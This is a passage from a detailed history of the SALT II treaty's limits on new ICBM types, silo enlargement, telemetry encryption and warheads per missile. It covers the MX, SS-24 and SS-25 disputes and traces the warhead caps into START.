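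Carter described the plan to reporters on 30 March, as he was receiving dispatches from Moscow. He said that congressional leaders, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all considered the offer fair (Carter, 1977, *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*). The Soviet government had not accepted it. Carter said he had seen no specific Soviet reasons, and he guessed that so radical a departure needed more time.

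Gromyko explained his objections to Vance in Geneva in May, calling the proposals one-sided and harmful to Soviet security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks. According to American records of the negotiations in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the Soviets also rejected the plan as inconsistent with Vladivostok. They turned down Vance's simpler alternative of signing the Vladivostok terms and postponing the two hardest disputes, which concerned American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber.

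Gromyko's complaint had some merit. The proposal limited ICBMs with MIRVs to 550, exactly the number of Minuteman IIIs the United States already had. It also limited modern heavy missiles, which only the Soviet Union had, to 150. Carter put the Soviet total at 308, including the older SS-9. The Americans would have given up an ICBM that did not yet exist, while the Soviets would have had to destroy missiles in service. But the ban on modification would have hurt the Americans at least as much as the Soviets, because the United States was then improving its existing missiles instead of fielding new ones.

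According to a record by the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, published by the National Security Archive, Vance had also told him a week before the Moscow meeting that if Moscow accepted the plan, the United States would accept the Soviet position that Backfire was not an intercontinental bomber. The offer did not change the outcome. Both countries had been improving their weapons for nearly five years since SALT I and had programmes they did not want to stop. Gromyko made a similar point in Moscow when he argued for strict limits on cruise missiles. He told Vance that once a country has developed and deployed a weapon, limiting it becomes many times harder and sometimes impossible.

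### Bargaining over one exception

The United States dropped its proposals to ban changes to existing missiles and to cap tests, but a weaker version of the ban on new ICBMs survived. From then on the two governments argued about exceptions to that ban, and each asked for one that matched its own plans.

In April 1978, Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that Gromyko would accept a ban on new ICBM types only if the permitted exception carried a single warhead. The Soviet Union was preparing a new single-warhead missile, while the United States had no programme for one and wanted the MX, which was to carry many warheads. According to the Office of the Historian's record of their July talks, Vance told Gromyko that this condition would stop the Americans from testing any new ICBM while the Soviets went ahead with theirs.

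Moscow had also offered a complete ban on new ICBM types until the end of 1985. Vance called this constructive, since it showed that the Soviets could do without their new missile, but he answered with a compromise that let each side flight-test one new ICBM and deploy none before 1986. Gromyko replied that he could accept one new type for each side, with one warhead or several as each side chose, if the Americans gave way on cruise missiles, Backfire and the timing of reductions. Each government's preferred rule would have allowed its own next missile, and the final treaty adopted Gromyko's version of the exception.

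According to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, the use of codes in missile tests and the definition of a new type were two technical questions that stayed open until near the end of the negotiations. On the definition, the Americans had asked in 1978 for limits on changes to each stage of a missile and to the device that releases its warheads. The final text applies its measurements to the missile as a whole and sets no separate size limits for these parts.

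### Article IV of SALT II

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. In Article I, each party promised to limit its strategic arms "quantitatively and qualitatively" (American Presidency Project text). Article IV contains most of the rules on quality. The National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* prints the agreed statements that define Article IV's terms, placing each below the paragraph it explains.

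Paragraph 4 replaced the vague silo rule of 1972 with a limit of 32 percent on any increase in a silo's original internal volume, whether by widening the silo, deepening it or both. Widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by almost exactly 32 percent, which is the most that the Americans' 1975 formula would have allowed. "Original" meant the dimensions on 26 May 1972, or on the day the silo became operational if that was later, so a country could not add another 32 percent at each rebuild.

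SALT II defined heavy missiles, which SALT I had not done. An ICBM was heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM in service on the day of signature. The agreed statements identified that missile as the SS-19, so the missile that the 1972 rule had failed to block became the upper limit of the light class. Paragraph 7 also banned any ICBM heavier than the SS-18, the heaviest existing heavy missile.

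The treaty banned new fixed ICBM launchers and the conversion of light ones into heavy ones, so the United States could not build a heavy ICBM force to match the Soviet one. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the talks and opposed the result, counted this among the main American concessions.

Paragraph 9 banned both countries from flight-testing or deploying a new type of ICBM, except that each could have one new light type. An ICBM counted as new if it differed from the ICBMs flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in any one of these respects:

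- the number of stages;
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage;
- the length, the largest diameter, the launch-weight or the throw-weight, by more than 5 percent.

The 5 percent rule applied to decreases as well as increases. Otherwise, a country could have presented a smaller and quite different missile as a modified version of an old one. But the treaty allowed larger decreases in weight if they came only from carrying fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys, with or without loading less propellant.

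### A worked example

Suppose a country had tested a missile with three solid-fuel stages by May 1979. The missile is 20 metres long and 1.80 metres wide, weighs 40,000 kilograms at launch and has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, including 750 kilograms for its three re-entry vehicles. A modified version counts as the same type only if it is 19 to 21 metres long and 1.71 to 1.89 metres wide, weighs 38,000 to 42,000 kilograms at launch and has a throw-weight of 950 to 1,050 kilograms.

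| Change to the missile | Effect on the measured features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance twice as accurate, same weight | None | Same type |
| Warheads with twice the yield, same weight | None | Same type |
| Longer second stage | Length up 4 percent, launch-weight up 4 percent | Same type |
| Longer second stage and heavier payload | As above, and throw-weight up 7 percent | New type |
| Liquid fuel in the third stage, same size and weight | Propellant type changes | New type |
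| Small fourth stage, total weight up 2 percent | Number of stages changes | New type |
| Lighter casing | Launch-weight down 6 percent | New type |
| One re-entry vehicle removed | Throw-weight down 25 percent | Same type |

The fixed comparison date kept a country from exceeding the limits through a series of small changes. If it lengthened a missile by 4 percent and later by another 4 percent, the missile would be about 8 percent longer than the version of May 1979 and would count as new. The weight limits also made it less useful to enlarge a missile within the length and diameter limits. Adding 5 percent to both length and diameter would increase the missile's volume by almost 16 percent, but the country could not fill the extra space with fuel, because launch-weight could rise by only 5 percent.

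The one permitted new type needed a different rule because designers change a missile during its early tests. Every missile of the type had to have the same number of stages, and the same type of propellant in each stage, as the first one launched. Length, diameter and the two weights could vary until the 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment began if that came earlier, after which the 5 percent limit applied. Over the last twelve launches before that cut-off, none of the four could vary by more than 10 percent between any two launches.

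If a country tests a new missile 25 times before deploying it, the twelve launches that count are 14 to 25. If their throw-weights range from 2,900 to 3,150 kilograms, the spread is under 9 percent and the design passes. If they range from 2,800 to 3,150, the spread is 12.5 percent and the design breaks the rule. If the 25th launch establishes a throw-weight of 3,100 kilograms, the throw-weight of later versions must stay between 2,945 and 3,255.

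A government could exploit this sequence by firing eleven missiles with a throw-weight of 3,000 kilograms and a twelfth with 3,300, exactly 10 percent more. If the last value became the baseline, the 5 percent allowance would permit 3,465 kilograms, about 15 percent above the first eleven. Both governments had to tell each other the dates of the first and cut-off launches, but the treaty did not require them to report the weights.

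### Accuracy

SALT II does not limit accuracy or yield, apart from any limit on yield imposed by a re-entry vehicle's weight. Article X allows modernisation and replacement unless another provision forbids it. A better guidance system could have broken the new-type rule only by being heavier, since guidance equipment can count towards throw-weight.

Better accuracy and higher yield were the most valuable improvements still available. Both raised K, the lethality parameter introduced earlier, but accuracy raised it faster. If a country used its whole 5 percent throw-weight allowance to increase yield, and yield rose in proportion to weight, K would rise by about 3 percent. Reducing the circular error probable (CEP) by 10 percent would raise K by 23 percent.

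The American Minuteman III is an example. When it entered service in 1970, it carried three warheads of 170 kilotons each. In the late 1970s the US Air Force improved the guidance of the whole force, and from about 1980 it gave 300 of the 550 missiles new warheads of 335 kilotons. Published estimates of accuracy vary, but commonly cited ones put the CEP at about 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) at first and about 0.12 (220 metres) after the guidance improvements.

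On those figures, K rose from about 7.7 to about 33.5, a factor of 4.4. The new warhead multiplied it by about 1.6 and the better guidance by about 2.8. By Hafemeister's formula, one warhead's chance of destroying a silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch rises from about 20 percent to about 62 percent, if the missile works. The upgraded missile kept the same stages and solid fuel and essentially the same size, so it was not a new type under the tests of paragraph 9.

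A rule on accuracy would have been hard to check because an observer can see where a test warhead lands but not where its owner aimed it. A government could aim some shots slightly off target so that foreign analysts would overestimate the missile's scatter. The American proposal of March 1977 avoided this problem by restricting tests and banning all modifications. It would have stopped the Minuteman III upgrades if Moscow had accepted it.

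### Watching flight tests

SALT II had no inspectors. Under Article XV, each country checked the other's compliance with its own national technical means, such as satellites and radars, and neither could interfere with the other's. Satellites could detect silos being rebuilt, but the best way to measure a missile's size and weight was to observe it in flight.

During a test, a missile radios data called telemetry to its engineers, including engine pressures, acceleration and the steps by which it releases its warheads. From 1977 a large radar called Cobra Dane, on the Alaskan island of Shemya, tracked warheads as they fell towards the Soviet test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The United States also had listening posts in northern Iran, close to the main Soviet launch site, but lost them in the Iranian revolution in early 1979.

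Analysts could calculate a missile's mass from its telemetry. An onboard accelerometer measures the engine's thrust divided by the missile's mass. If the thrust is 800,000 newtons and the accelerometer reads 20 metres per second squared, the mass is 40,000 kilograms. The reading is precise, but a foreign analyst has to estimate the thrust from engine pressures and other clues. A 5 percent error in the thrust causes a 5 percent error in the mass, which is as large as the margin between a modified missile and a new one.

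The treaty also did not provide agreed missile weights. It named the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM without stating its weight. The critic's paper in the CIA archive criticized this omission and called the administration's claim of a clear line between light and heavy missiles "absolutely false". That is an overstatement, since the treaty does draw a line and define how to measure it. But each government would have had to use its own estimates to place the line.

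### The rule on coded signals

These rules depended on readable telemetry. According to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, the Soviet Union used a complex code in July 1978 to hide the data its warheads sent back during tests over the Pacific. The Americans wanted the treaty to ban such coding, at least for the readings they needed.

The two sides compromised in a common understanding attached to Article XV. Under it, each party is "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption", but may not deliberately deny telemetry, for example by encryption, "whenever such denial impedes" verification of compliance with the treaty. Whether encryption was legal therefore depended on what a signal contained.

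The treaty limited launch-weight and throw-weight, so a country would break the rule if it coded the readings needed to estimate them. But the other side had to recognise that a coded channel carried those readings. To complain effectively, it might also have to reveal which signals it had collected and what it had learned from them, and its rival could then hide them better. Rowny called the compromise of December 1978 a "Catch 22". The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up after SALT I to discuss compliance, could hear such complaints but could not order a government to stop.

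The clause protected only information needed to check a treaty limit, and no limit applied to accuracy. A government could therefore encrypt its guidance readings, as long as those readings did not also reveal a limited feature such as weight.

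## What the one-new-missile rule did to the MX, SS-24 and SS-25

SALT II allowed each superpower to flight-test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. The United States chose the MX and the Soviet Union chose the SS-24, each with ten warheads. The Soviet Union then tested a smaller missile, the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of one it had built in the 1960s. The United States said it was a second new type and therefore forbidden.

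### Why one permitted type favoured a large missile

A government allowed only one new missile needs a design that will cover whatever it might want later. SALT II counted launchers, so a small missile used up as much of the ceiling as a large one. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to build 200 MXs, which would have carried 2,000 warheads, compared with 600 on the same number of Minuteman IIIs.

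A large missile also kept more options open, because a country could later remove warheads from its new missile but could not add them or make the missile much heavier. The treaty allowed up to ten warheads on the new type. But according to the agreed statements that the National Academies print with the treaty, a country that had tested its missile with only six by the 25th launch could never put more than six on it, so it made sense to test with ten from the start.

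The new missile also could not exceed the Soviet SS-19 in launch-weight or throw-weight. The table gives the figures commonly cited today. Its throw-weights match those the two governments declared for the 1991 START treaty, which defined throw-weight slightly differently.

| Missile | First flight test | Launch-weight (tonnes) | Throw-weight (kg) | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 (Soviet) | 1973 | 106 | 4,350 | 6 |
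| MX (American) | 1983 | 88 | 3,950 | 10 |
| SS-24 (Soviet) | 1982 | 105 | 4,050 | 10 |
| SS-13 (Soviet) | 1966 | 51 | 600 | 1 |
| SS-25 (Soviet) | 1983 | 45 | 1,000 | 1 |

### The MX

President Carter chose the size of the MX ten days before he signed SALT II. His deputy press secretary announced a "full-scale MX", saying that the treaty permitted it and that it was "as capable as any missile the Soviets can deploy" (Granum 1979, *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision*). The comparison held only for new missiles, because the Soviet Union could keep its 308 heavy SS-18s, each with more than twice the MX's throw-weight.

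The full-scale MX was 92 inches (2.3 metres) in diameter. The main alternative was a narrower missile that could also fit in a submarine. The Christian Science Monitor's *The MX* puts its diameter at 85 inches. Sharing a missile between the Air Force and the Navy would have saved money, but the new-type rule made this unattractive. The rule did not cover submarine missiles, so the Navy could build the smaller missile anyway. If the Air Force had adopted it too, the United States would have used its only permitted new ICBM on a missile it could already have at sea.

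The New York Review of Books noted that Carter's officials had been sceptical of the MX in 1977 and 1978, and argued that he approved it to win over senators who opposed SALT II. The White House vigorously denied this. If the magazine was right, the treaty did help the MX, but mainly because Carter needed senators' votes to ratify it. Senators who worried about the size of Soviet missiles would have wanted a large American one regardless of the rule on new types.

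The Air Force had wanted such a missile for years before the rule existed, and began work on the MX in the early 1970s. According to a Defense Department history, James Schlesinger, Defense Secretary from 1973 to 1975, complained that the Navy's Poseidon missile was too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, and wanted to use SALT to correct the American disadvantage in throw-weight. In 1978 Vance refused to limit the exception to single-warhead missiles because that would have ruled out the MX. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that the two sides settled on one new missile each so that the United States could go ahead with the MX.

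The weights support this reading. The MX was about 17 tonnes lighter than the SS-19, leaving a sixth of the permitted launch-weight unused, but it used 91 percent of the permitted throw-weight. The treaty's clearest effect was on the number of warheads. The MX's designers had made its upper stage big enough for twelve of the Minuteman III's newest warheads, but SALT II limited it to ten.

Carter had also promised that the MX would be mobile, so that a Soviet attack could not destroy it in its silo. The government planned to move the 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. President Ronald Reagan dropped that plan in 1981, and in 1982 Congress rejected his proposal to pack 100 missiles closely together in new silos. The new silos would also have been hard to reconcile with SALT II's ban on additional fixed launchers. Congress later limited the Air Force to 50 missiles in silos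 until there was a safer way to base them. The Air Force put those 50 into existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming between 1986 and 1988.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper by Fits and Starts* describes one more attempt to base the MX outside silos, a plan for 25 trains carrying two missiles each, which the government cancelled in 1991. The Air Force and its supporters had already admitted by 1989 that a force of 100 missiles was politically impossible, according to the same magazine's *The ICBM Problem Rolls On*. The United States ended up with 500 new warheads in the kind of silo that planners had wanted to keep the MX out of.

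### New submarine missiles

SALT II did not limit the number of new types of submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). In the American Presidency Project text, Article IX only requires that an SLBM not exceed the heaviest light ICBM in launch-weight or throw-weight, and Article IV limits each SLBM to fourteen warheads. The American Trident II, first tested in 1987, weighed about 59 tonnes, a little over half the weight the treaty would have allowed. The Soviet Union brought two new submarine missiles into service during the 1980s.

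Trident II could do much of the MX's job. During the debate over where to base the MX, the Christian Science Monitor argued that the next Trident missile would be just as accurate, though it would carry fewer warheads. Later estimates broadly agree, giving an MX warhead a yield of 0.3 megatons and a CEP of about 90 metres, and Trident II's larger warhead 0.475 megatons and perhaps 120 metres. By Hafemeister's formula, either would have at least a 98 percent chance of destroying a silo that could withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, if the missile worked. The rule on new types failed Gessert and Cover's test of distinctiveness, because a weapon the rule didn't cover could do the same job.

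### The SS-24

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a solid-fuel missile with ten warheads and, according to The Washington Post, notified the United States that this was its one new type. The United States called it the SS-24. It weighed about 1 percent less than the SS-19 and had 93 percent of its throw-weight, so it came much closer to the ceiling than the MX did.

The SS-24 looks like a missile sized to fit the treaty, but other explanations are possible. Later accounts commonly describe an early design with a single warhead, which the Soviet government replaced with a ten-warhead design in June 1979. Carter approved the MX and signed SALT II with Brezhnev that same month, so we can't tell from the dates whether Soviet planners were reacting to the treaty or to the American missile. The SS-24 also had to fit into existing silos and railway cars, which would have limited its size even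 without a treaty. The Soviet Union eventually deployed about 90, including 36 on trains.

Moscow still wanted the single-warhead missile it had been preparing in 1978, even after it had used the exception for the SS-24.

### Was the SS-25 a modernised SS-13?

The SS-25 first flew in February 1983, according to a State Department paper. It was a three-stage, solid-fuel missile with one warhead, launched from a truck. The United States protested that it was a second new type. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reported that in June 1985 the Soviet government, through its news agency Tass, denied that a second new type existed and said it was modernising the old SS-13 in strict accordance with the treaty.

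The SS-13 was an unlikely legal baseline for the SS-25. *RT-2PM*, the Federation of American Scientists' page on the SS-25, traces the missile to two mobile missiles of the 1970s, the SS-16 and the SS-20. The SS-20 could not serve as the baseline because it lacked the range of an ICBM, and the SS-16 could not because the Soviet Union had promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy it. That left the SS-13, the only other three-stage solid-fuel ICBM in Soviet service.

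Compared with the SS-13, the SS-25 stayed within many of the limits in the new-type test. The two missiles had the same number of stages and type of propellant, and commonly cited figures for their length and diameter differ by only about 2 percent. The American case that the SS-25 was a new type rested on throw-weight. By 1986 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was saying publicly that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference.

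Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. He published no figures for either missile. To qualify as a modification, the SS-25 could have at most 1.05 times the throw-weight of the SS-13, and the American estimates put the ratio at 1.5. If the errors were equal in size, each estimate would have had to be off by about 20 percent to bring the true ratio within the limit.

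The American estimates probably contained errors. Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, explained that American intelligence knew less about the SS-13 than about newer Soviet missiles, because the SS-13 dated from the 1960s and the Soviet Union had deployed few of them. The critic whose paper is in the CIA archive reported that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet ICBMs were uncertain by about 10 percent, twice the treaty's margin. The rule therefore could not have settled a close case, but the SS-25 was not a close case on the American figures. Even if the United States had overestimated the SS-25's throw-weight by 10 percent and underestimated the SS-13's by 10 percent, the SS-25's would still have been 24 percent greater.

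Soviet declarations for START later supported the American claim that the SS-25 was a new type. They listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, which is two-thirds more. The difference between the SALT II and START definitions is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The SS-25 was also about 12 percent lighter at launch, which would have made it a new type on that measure too, since the 5 percent rule applied to decreases as well as increases. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms adviser, had earlier said of the SS-25, "It doesn't look anything like the SS-13" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*).

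During the 1980s neither side could prove its case. The Soviet Union encoded much of the telemetry that analysts needed to estimate throw-weight, and American officials told The Washington Post that it encoded the SS-25's most heavily. Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator of SALT II, thought the Soviets had increased the coding when it became clear that the United States would not ratify the treaty, though he called this a subjective view.

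The Standing Consultative Commission might have resolved the matter. Miller recalled that in the 1970s, when the United States suspected the Soviet Union of building forbidden missile silos, Moscow supplied information showing that the new structures did not hold missiles. In the 1980s, he wrote, Moscow was unwilling to discuss compliance with SALT II because the United States had refused to ratify the treaty. START was more practical, with declared weights for every missile and a looser test for new types. General Rowny recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers memoir that a missile's throw-weight could rise by 21 percent before the missile counted as a new type.

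### The half-of-throw-weight argument

American officials had a fallback argument in case Moscow was right about the SS-13. If an existing type of ICBM carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, SALT II required the re-entry vehicle to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight. Without such a rule, a country could test a missile with one small warhead and plenty of spare capacity, then quickly add more warheads.

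The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive that Reagan issued that February, found a violation whether the SS-25 was an existing type or a new one. If it was an existing type, its re-entry vehicle was too light and the tests broke this rule. If it was a new type, the Soviet Union had already used its exception on the SS-24.

Both charges relied on the American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight, so they were less independent than they looked. If the re-entry vehicle appeared to be 45 percent of the throw-weight, but analysts had overestimated the throw-weight by 20 percent, the true share would be 54 percent and the missile would comply. An error of the kind Akhromeyev alleged could therefore have weakened both charges, although the figures declared later make such an error unlikely.

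The directive classed the SS-25 tests as violations of a Soviet "political commitment" to observe SALT II, since the United States had not ratified the treaty. It found a breach of legal obligation only in Soviet conduct before 1981, while the treaty was still awaiting ratification.

### The small missile of 1983

In April 1983 a commission appointed by Reagan and led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, recommended putting 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos and developing a much smaller ICBM with one warhead, which became known as Midgetman. Many strategists thought Midgetman would make nuclear war less likely. An attacker who aimed two warheads at an MX silo could destroy ten, which gave an advantage to striking first. The same attacker would have to use two warheads to destroy a single Midgetman warhead, and might not find the missile at all if it was mobile.

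SALT II did not allow both the MX and Midgetman. Midgetman was to weigh about 13.6 tonnes, 59 percent less than the lightest ICBM the United States then had, the Minuteman II, which weighed about 33 tonnes. It was therefore too light to count as a modification. The United States could still have used its one exception for Midgetman, because the MX did not fly until June 1983, but the commission wanted both missiles and Reagan agreed.

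The rule had helped to create this problem by giving each side a reason to make its one new missile large. Five years after Vance turned down an exception for single-warhead missiles, the American commission wanted a missile of that kind. The Soviet SS-25 was much like the one the commission had in mind, a mobile missile with one warhead. The MX and SS-24, which complied with the rule, threatened the other side's silos more than the SS-25, which broke it.

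The rule did little to delay Midgetman, because it banned flight-testing and deploying a second new type but not designing one. In 1986 officials told The Washington Post that the programme did not violate the treaty because it was far from the testing stage. SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, and Midgetman first flew in 1989. The programme's main difficulties were cost, a weight that advisers wanted to raise to 16.8 tonnes, and a Congress divided between MX and Midgetman. President George H. W. Bush cancelled it in 1992.

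The Soviet Union suspected that the argument over the SS-25 was a pretext for Midgetman, and Tass said so in June 1985. The commission had proposed the small missile on other grounds, before Washington made any formal charge about the SS-25. But Reagan used the dispute to defend the programme. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), he reserved the right to respond in proportion to the Soviet violation and called Midgetman "particularly relevant in this regard".

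### How observance of SALT II ended

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate in June 1979. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on it. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive site, records that Carter and Brezhnev each promised to comply as long as the other did. Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, said in May 1982 that he would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union did the same.

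For the next four years the United States stayed within the numerical limits. When a new Trident submarine went to sea in 1985, the United States agreed to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine to stay under the ceiling on missiles with MIRVs. In the June 1985 statement, Reagan said that some alleged violations could be corrected but that the testing of the SS-25 was by its nature "irreversible". A country with too many launchers can destroy some, but it cannot undo a flight test or erase what its engineers learned. The only remedy Reagan could offer was a matching American missile.

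In October 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-25 and called it an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. A White House directive of December 1985 found that the Soviet Union also had more than 2,504 missile launchers and heavy bombers, the total it had when it signed SALT II, and that its promise to observe the treaty barred it from exceeding that total. The United States had thus accused the Soviet Union of breaking limits on both new missile types and numbers, although excess launchers were easier to count and correct.

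The treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if both countries had ratified it. The United States kept observing its limits for a few more months. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that he would dismantle two more Poseidon submarines but that future decisions about American forces would depend on the Soviet threat "and not on standards contained in the SALT structure". His statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), cited the three reports he had sent to Congress on Soviet violations.

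The United States first exceeded a SALT II limit on 28 November 1986, when the Air Force put into service its 131st B-52 bomber armed with long-range cruise missiles. That took the combined total of these bombers and MIRVed missiles above the limit of 1,320. The Soviet Union kept deploying the SS-25 and had 288 by 1990.

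## Caps on warheads per missile, from SALT II to the end of New START

SALT II also limited how many warheads each missile could carry, and this limit caused much less trouble than the rule on new missile types. In the dispute over the SS-25, the two governments disagreed about the missile's throw-weight but not about its warhead count, which was one. Later treaties continued to limit warheads, though the form of the limit changed several times before New START expired in February 2026.

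### Why dividing the payload alarmed both sides

A missile can use its throw-weight to carry a few large warheads or many small ones. Strategists call dividing the throw-weight among more warheads "fractionation", and it worried them mainly because each extra warhead could attack another silo.

A missile with ten warheads that attacks silos holding single-warhead missiles, with two warheads aimed at each silo, can destroy at most five silos. Hafemeister's figures for the Soviet SS-18 are a 65 percent chance that a warhead destroys its silo and an 80 to 90 percent chance that the missile works. Each warhead therefore has about a 55 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of two succeeds is 1 − 0.45², or 80 percent, so the missile destroys four silos on average. This assumes that the two warheads fail independently, which an attacker can arrange by taking them from different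 missiles.

The attacker has used one missile to destroy four, which is a good exchange under a treaty that counts launchers. In warheads it is a poor one, since ten warheads have destroyed four. The result depends on how many warheads the target missiles carry:

| Warheads on each target missile | Warheads the attacker uses | Missiles destroyed | Warheads destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
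| 3 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 40 |

The attacker destroys more warheads than it uses once each target carries more than 2.5. A missile with many warheads is therefore useful in a first strike and also an attractive target for one.

The effect is greatest when both sides have such missiles. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker that aims two warheads at each silo destroys 80 percent of its targets. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles can target only 500 silos. It destroys 400 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 600. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles. It destroys 800 missiles and keeps 8,000 warheads, while its victim has 2,000. In a crisis, each government would have a reason to fire first. Submarines at sea do not create the same incentive,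 because an attacker cannot find them reliably.

The Soviet Union had cause for concern because it kept a larger share of its warheads in silos and the United States was making its warheads more accurate. American planners worried most about the SS-18, whose throw-weight was about 8,800 kilograms. The MX used about 395 kilograms of throw-weight per warhead, and at that rate an SS-18 could have carried 22 warheads. With ten warheads each, the 308 SS-18s carried 3,080, too few to attack all 4,600 shelters that the Carter administration planned for the MX. With 22 each, they would have carried almost 6,800.

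### SALT II's caps

SALT II capped each existing type of ICBM at the largest number of re-entry vehicles it had flown with by 1 May 1979. The treaty text printed by the National Academies lists those numbers, along with ceilings for missiles that did not yet exist.

| Missile | Most re-entry vehicles allowed |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III (American) | 7 tested, but the United States promised no more than 3 |
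| SS-17 (Soviet) | 4 |
| SS-19 (Soviet) | 6 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 10 |
| The one new light ICBM for each side | 10 |
| Any SLBM | 14 |

Because the United States had once tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads, it declared under SALT II that it had no plans to test or deploy the missile with more than three and would not do so while the treaty lasted. The 550 missiles carried 1,650 warheads in total, and would have carried 3,850 with seven each.

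SLBMs had a looser ceiling of fourteen warheads, the number the American Poseidon had flown with. It applied to every submarine missile on either side. The American Trident I and the Soviet SS-N-18 had each flown with seven, so the treaty let both countries double the number of warheads on those missiles.

SALT II also capped launchers for missiles with MIRVs at 1,200, of which no more than 820 could be for ICBMs. Since no ICBM was allowed more than ten warheads, these rules limited each side to 8,200 warheads on ICBMs with MIRVs. A launcher counted towards the caps if its type had ever launched a missile with MIRVs, even if it now held a single-warhead missile. The treaty also counted every ICBM launcher in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where observers had trouble telling silos for missiles with MIRVs from silos for single-warhead missiles.

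### Closing the ways around the caps

A government could have kept to the cap and still prepared to exceed it. The top stage of a missile with MIRVs, often called the bus, releases its warheads one at a time, turning and adjusting its speed to aim each one. Engineers would have learned how to deliver fourteen warheads by testing a bus that released ten and then made four more aiming manoeuvres with nothing to release.

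An agreed statement therefore limited release manoeuvres as well as warheads. During a test, a missile could not perform more "procedures for releasing or for dispensing" than its warhead cap allowed, whether or not a warhead came off. Manoeuvres to release decoys, which are meant to confuse defences, counted toward the cap only if they were the same as those used to release warheads.

Each side could also get around the cap by making its warheads lighter. Replacing ten 200-kilogram warheads with ten 100-kilogram ones would free 1,000 kilograms, enough to add ten more later. SALT II therefore barred each side from putting warheads on an existing type of MIRVed ICBM if they were lighter than the lightest already tested on that type. A single warhead on a missile without an aiming device could not weigh less than the lightest warhead on any of that country's MIRVed ICBMs. The half-of-throw-weight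 rule from the SS-25 dispute was part of the same set of rules.

The weight rules covered only ICBMs that had flown by May 1979, so they did not apply to the MX, the SS-24 or any submarine missile. Compliance with the weight rules was also much harder to check than the number of warheads.

### Attribution under START

The next treaty to limit warheads was START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991 and which took effect in December 1994. It kept the cap on warheads per missile and added a cap on the total. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. A separate limit of 154 heavy ICBMs with 1,540 warheads cut the SS-18 force in half.

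START counted warheads by attribution rather than by opening every missile. Each missile of a given type counted as carrying the same agreed number of warheads, regardless of how many it held. For existing types, the two governments recorded the numbers in a shared database. For a new type, the number was the most re-entry vehicles it had carried in flight, and START kept SALT II's practice of also counting release manoeuvres in which nothing was released.

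For new types with a warhead section of an existing design, and for all new types with a single warhead, the attributed number also could not be less than 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest warhead, rounded down. For example, a new missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and one 110-kilogram warhead would count as four warheads (480 divided by 110 is 4.4), even if it had never flown with more than one. The formula served much the same purpose as SALT II's weight rules, but it added to a country's count instead of banning the missile.

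START allowed no missile more than ten re-entry vehicles and barred any increase in the number attributed to a type. Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more than its attributed number. Inspectors could visit missile bases and check the front end of a missile they chose, so governments no longer had to rely only on watching flight tests.

### Downloading

Under attribution, a Minuteman III with one warhead would still count as three unless the treaty allowed its owner to declare a lower number. Negotiators used the term "downloading" for removing some of a missile's warheads while keeping the missile. Downloading saved money, because a country could reduce its warheads without destroying missiles. But it left empty places on each missile, and a government that had stored the removed warheads could put them back.

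START allowed each side to subtract at most 1,250 warheads from its count by downloading missiles, which means reducing the number of warheads they carry. The United States could download the Minuteman III and up to two other types. The Soviet Union could subtract four warheads for each SS-N-18, a submarine missile that had flown with seven, and could also download up to two other types. Reductions on those other types could not exceed 500 warheads in total or four on any one missile. Neither side could download a heavy ICBM.

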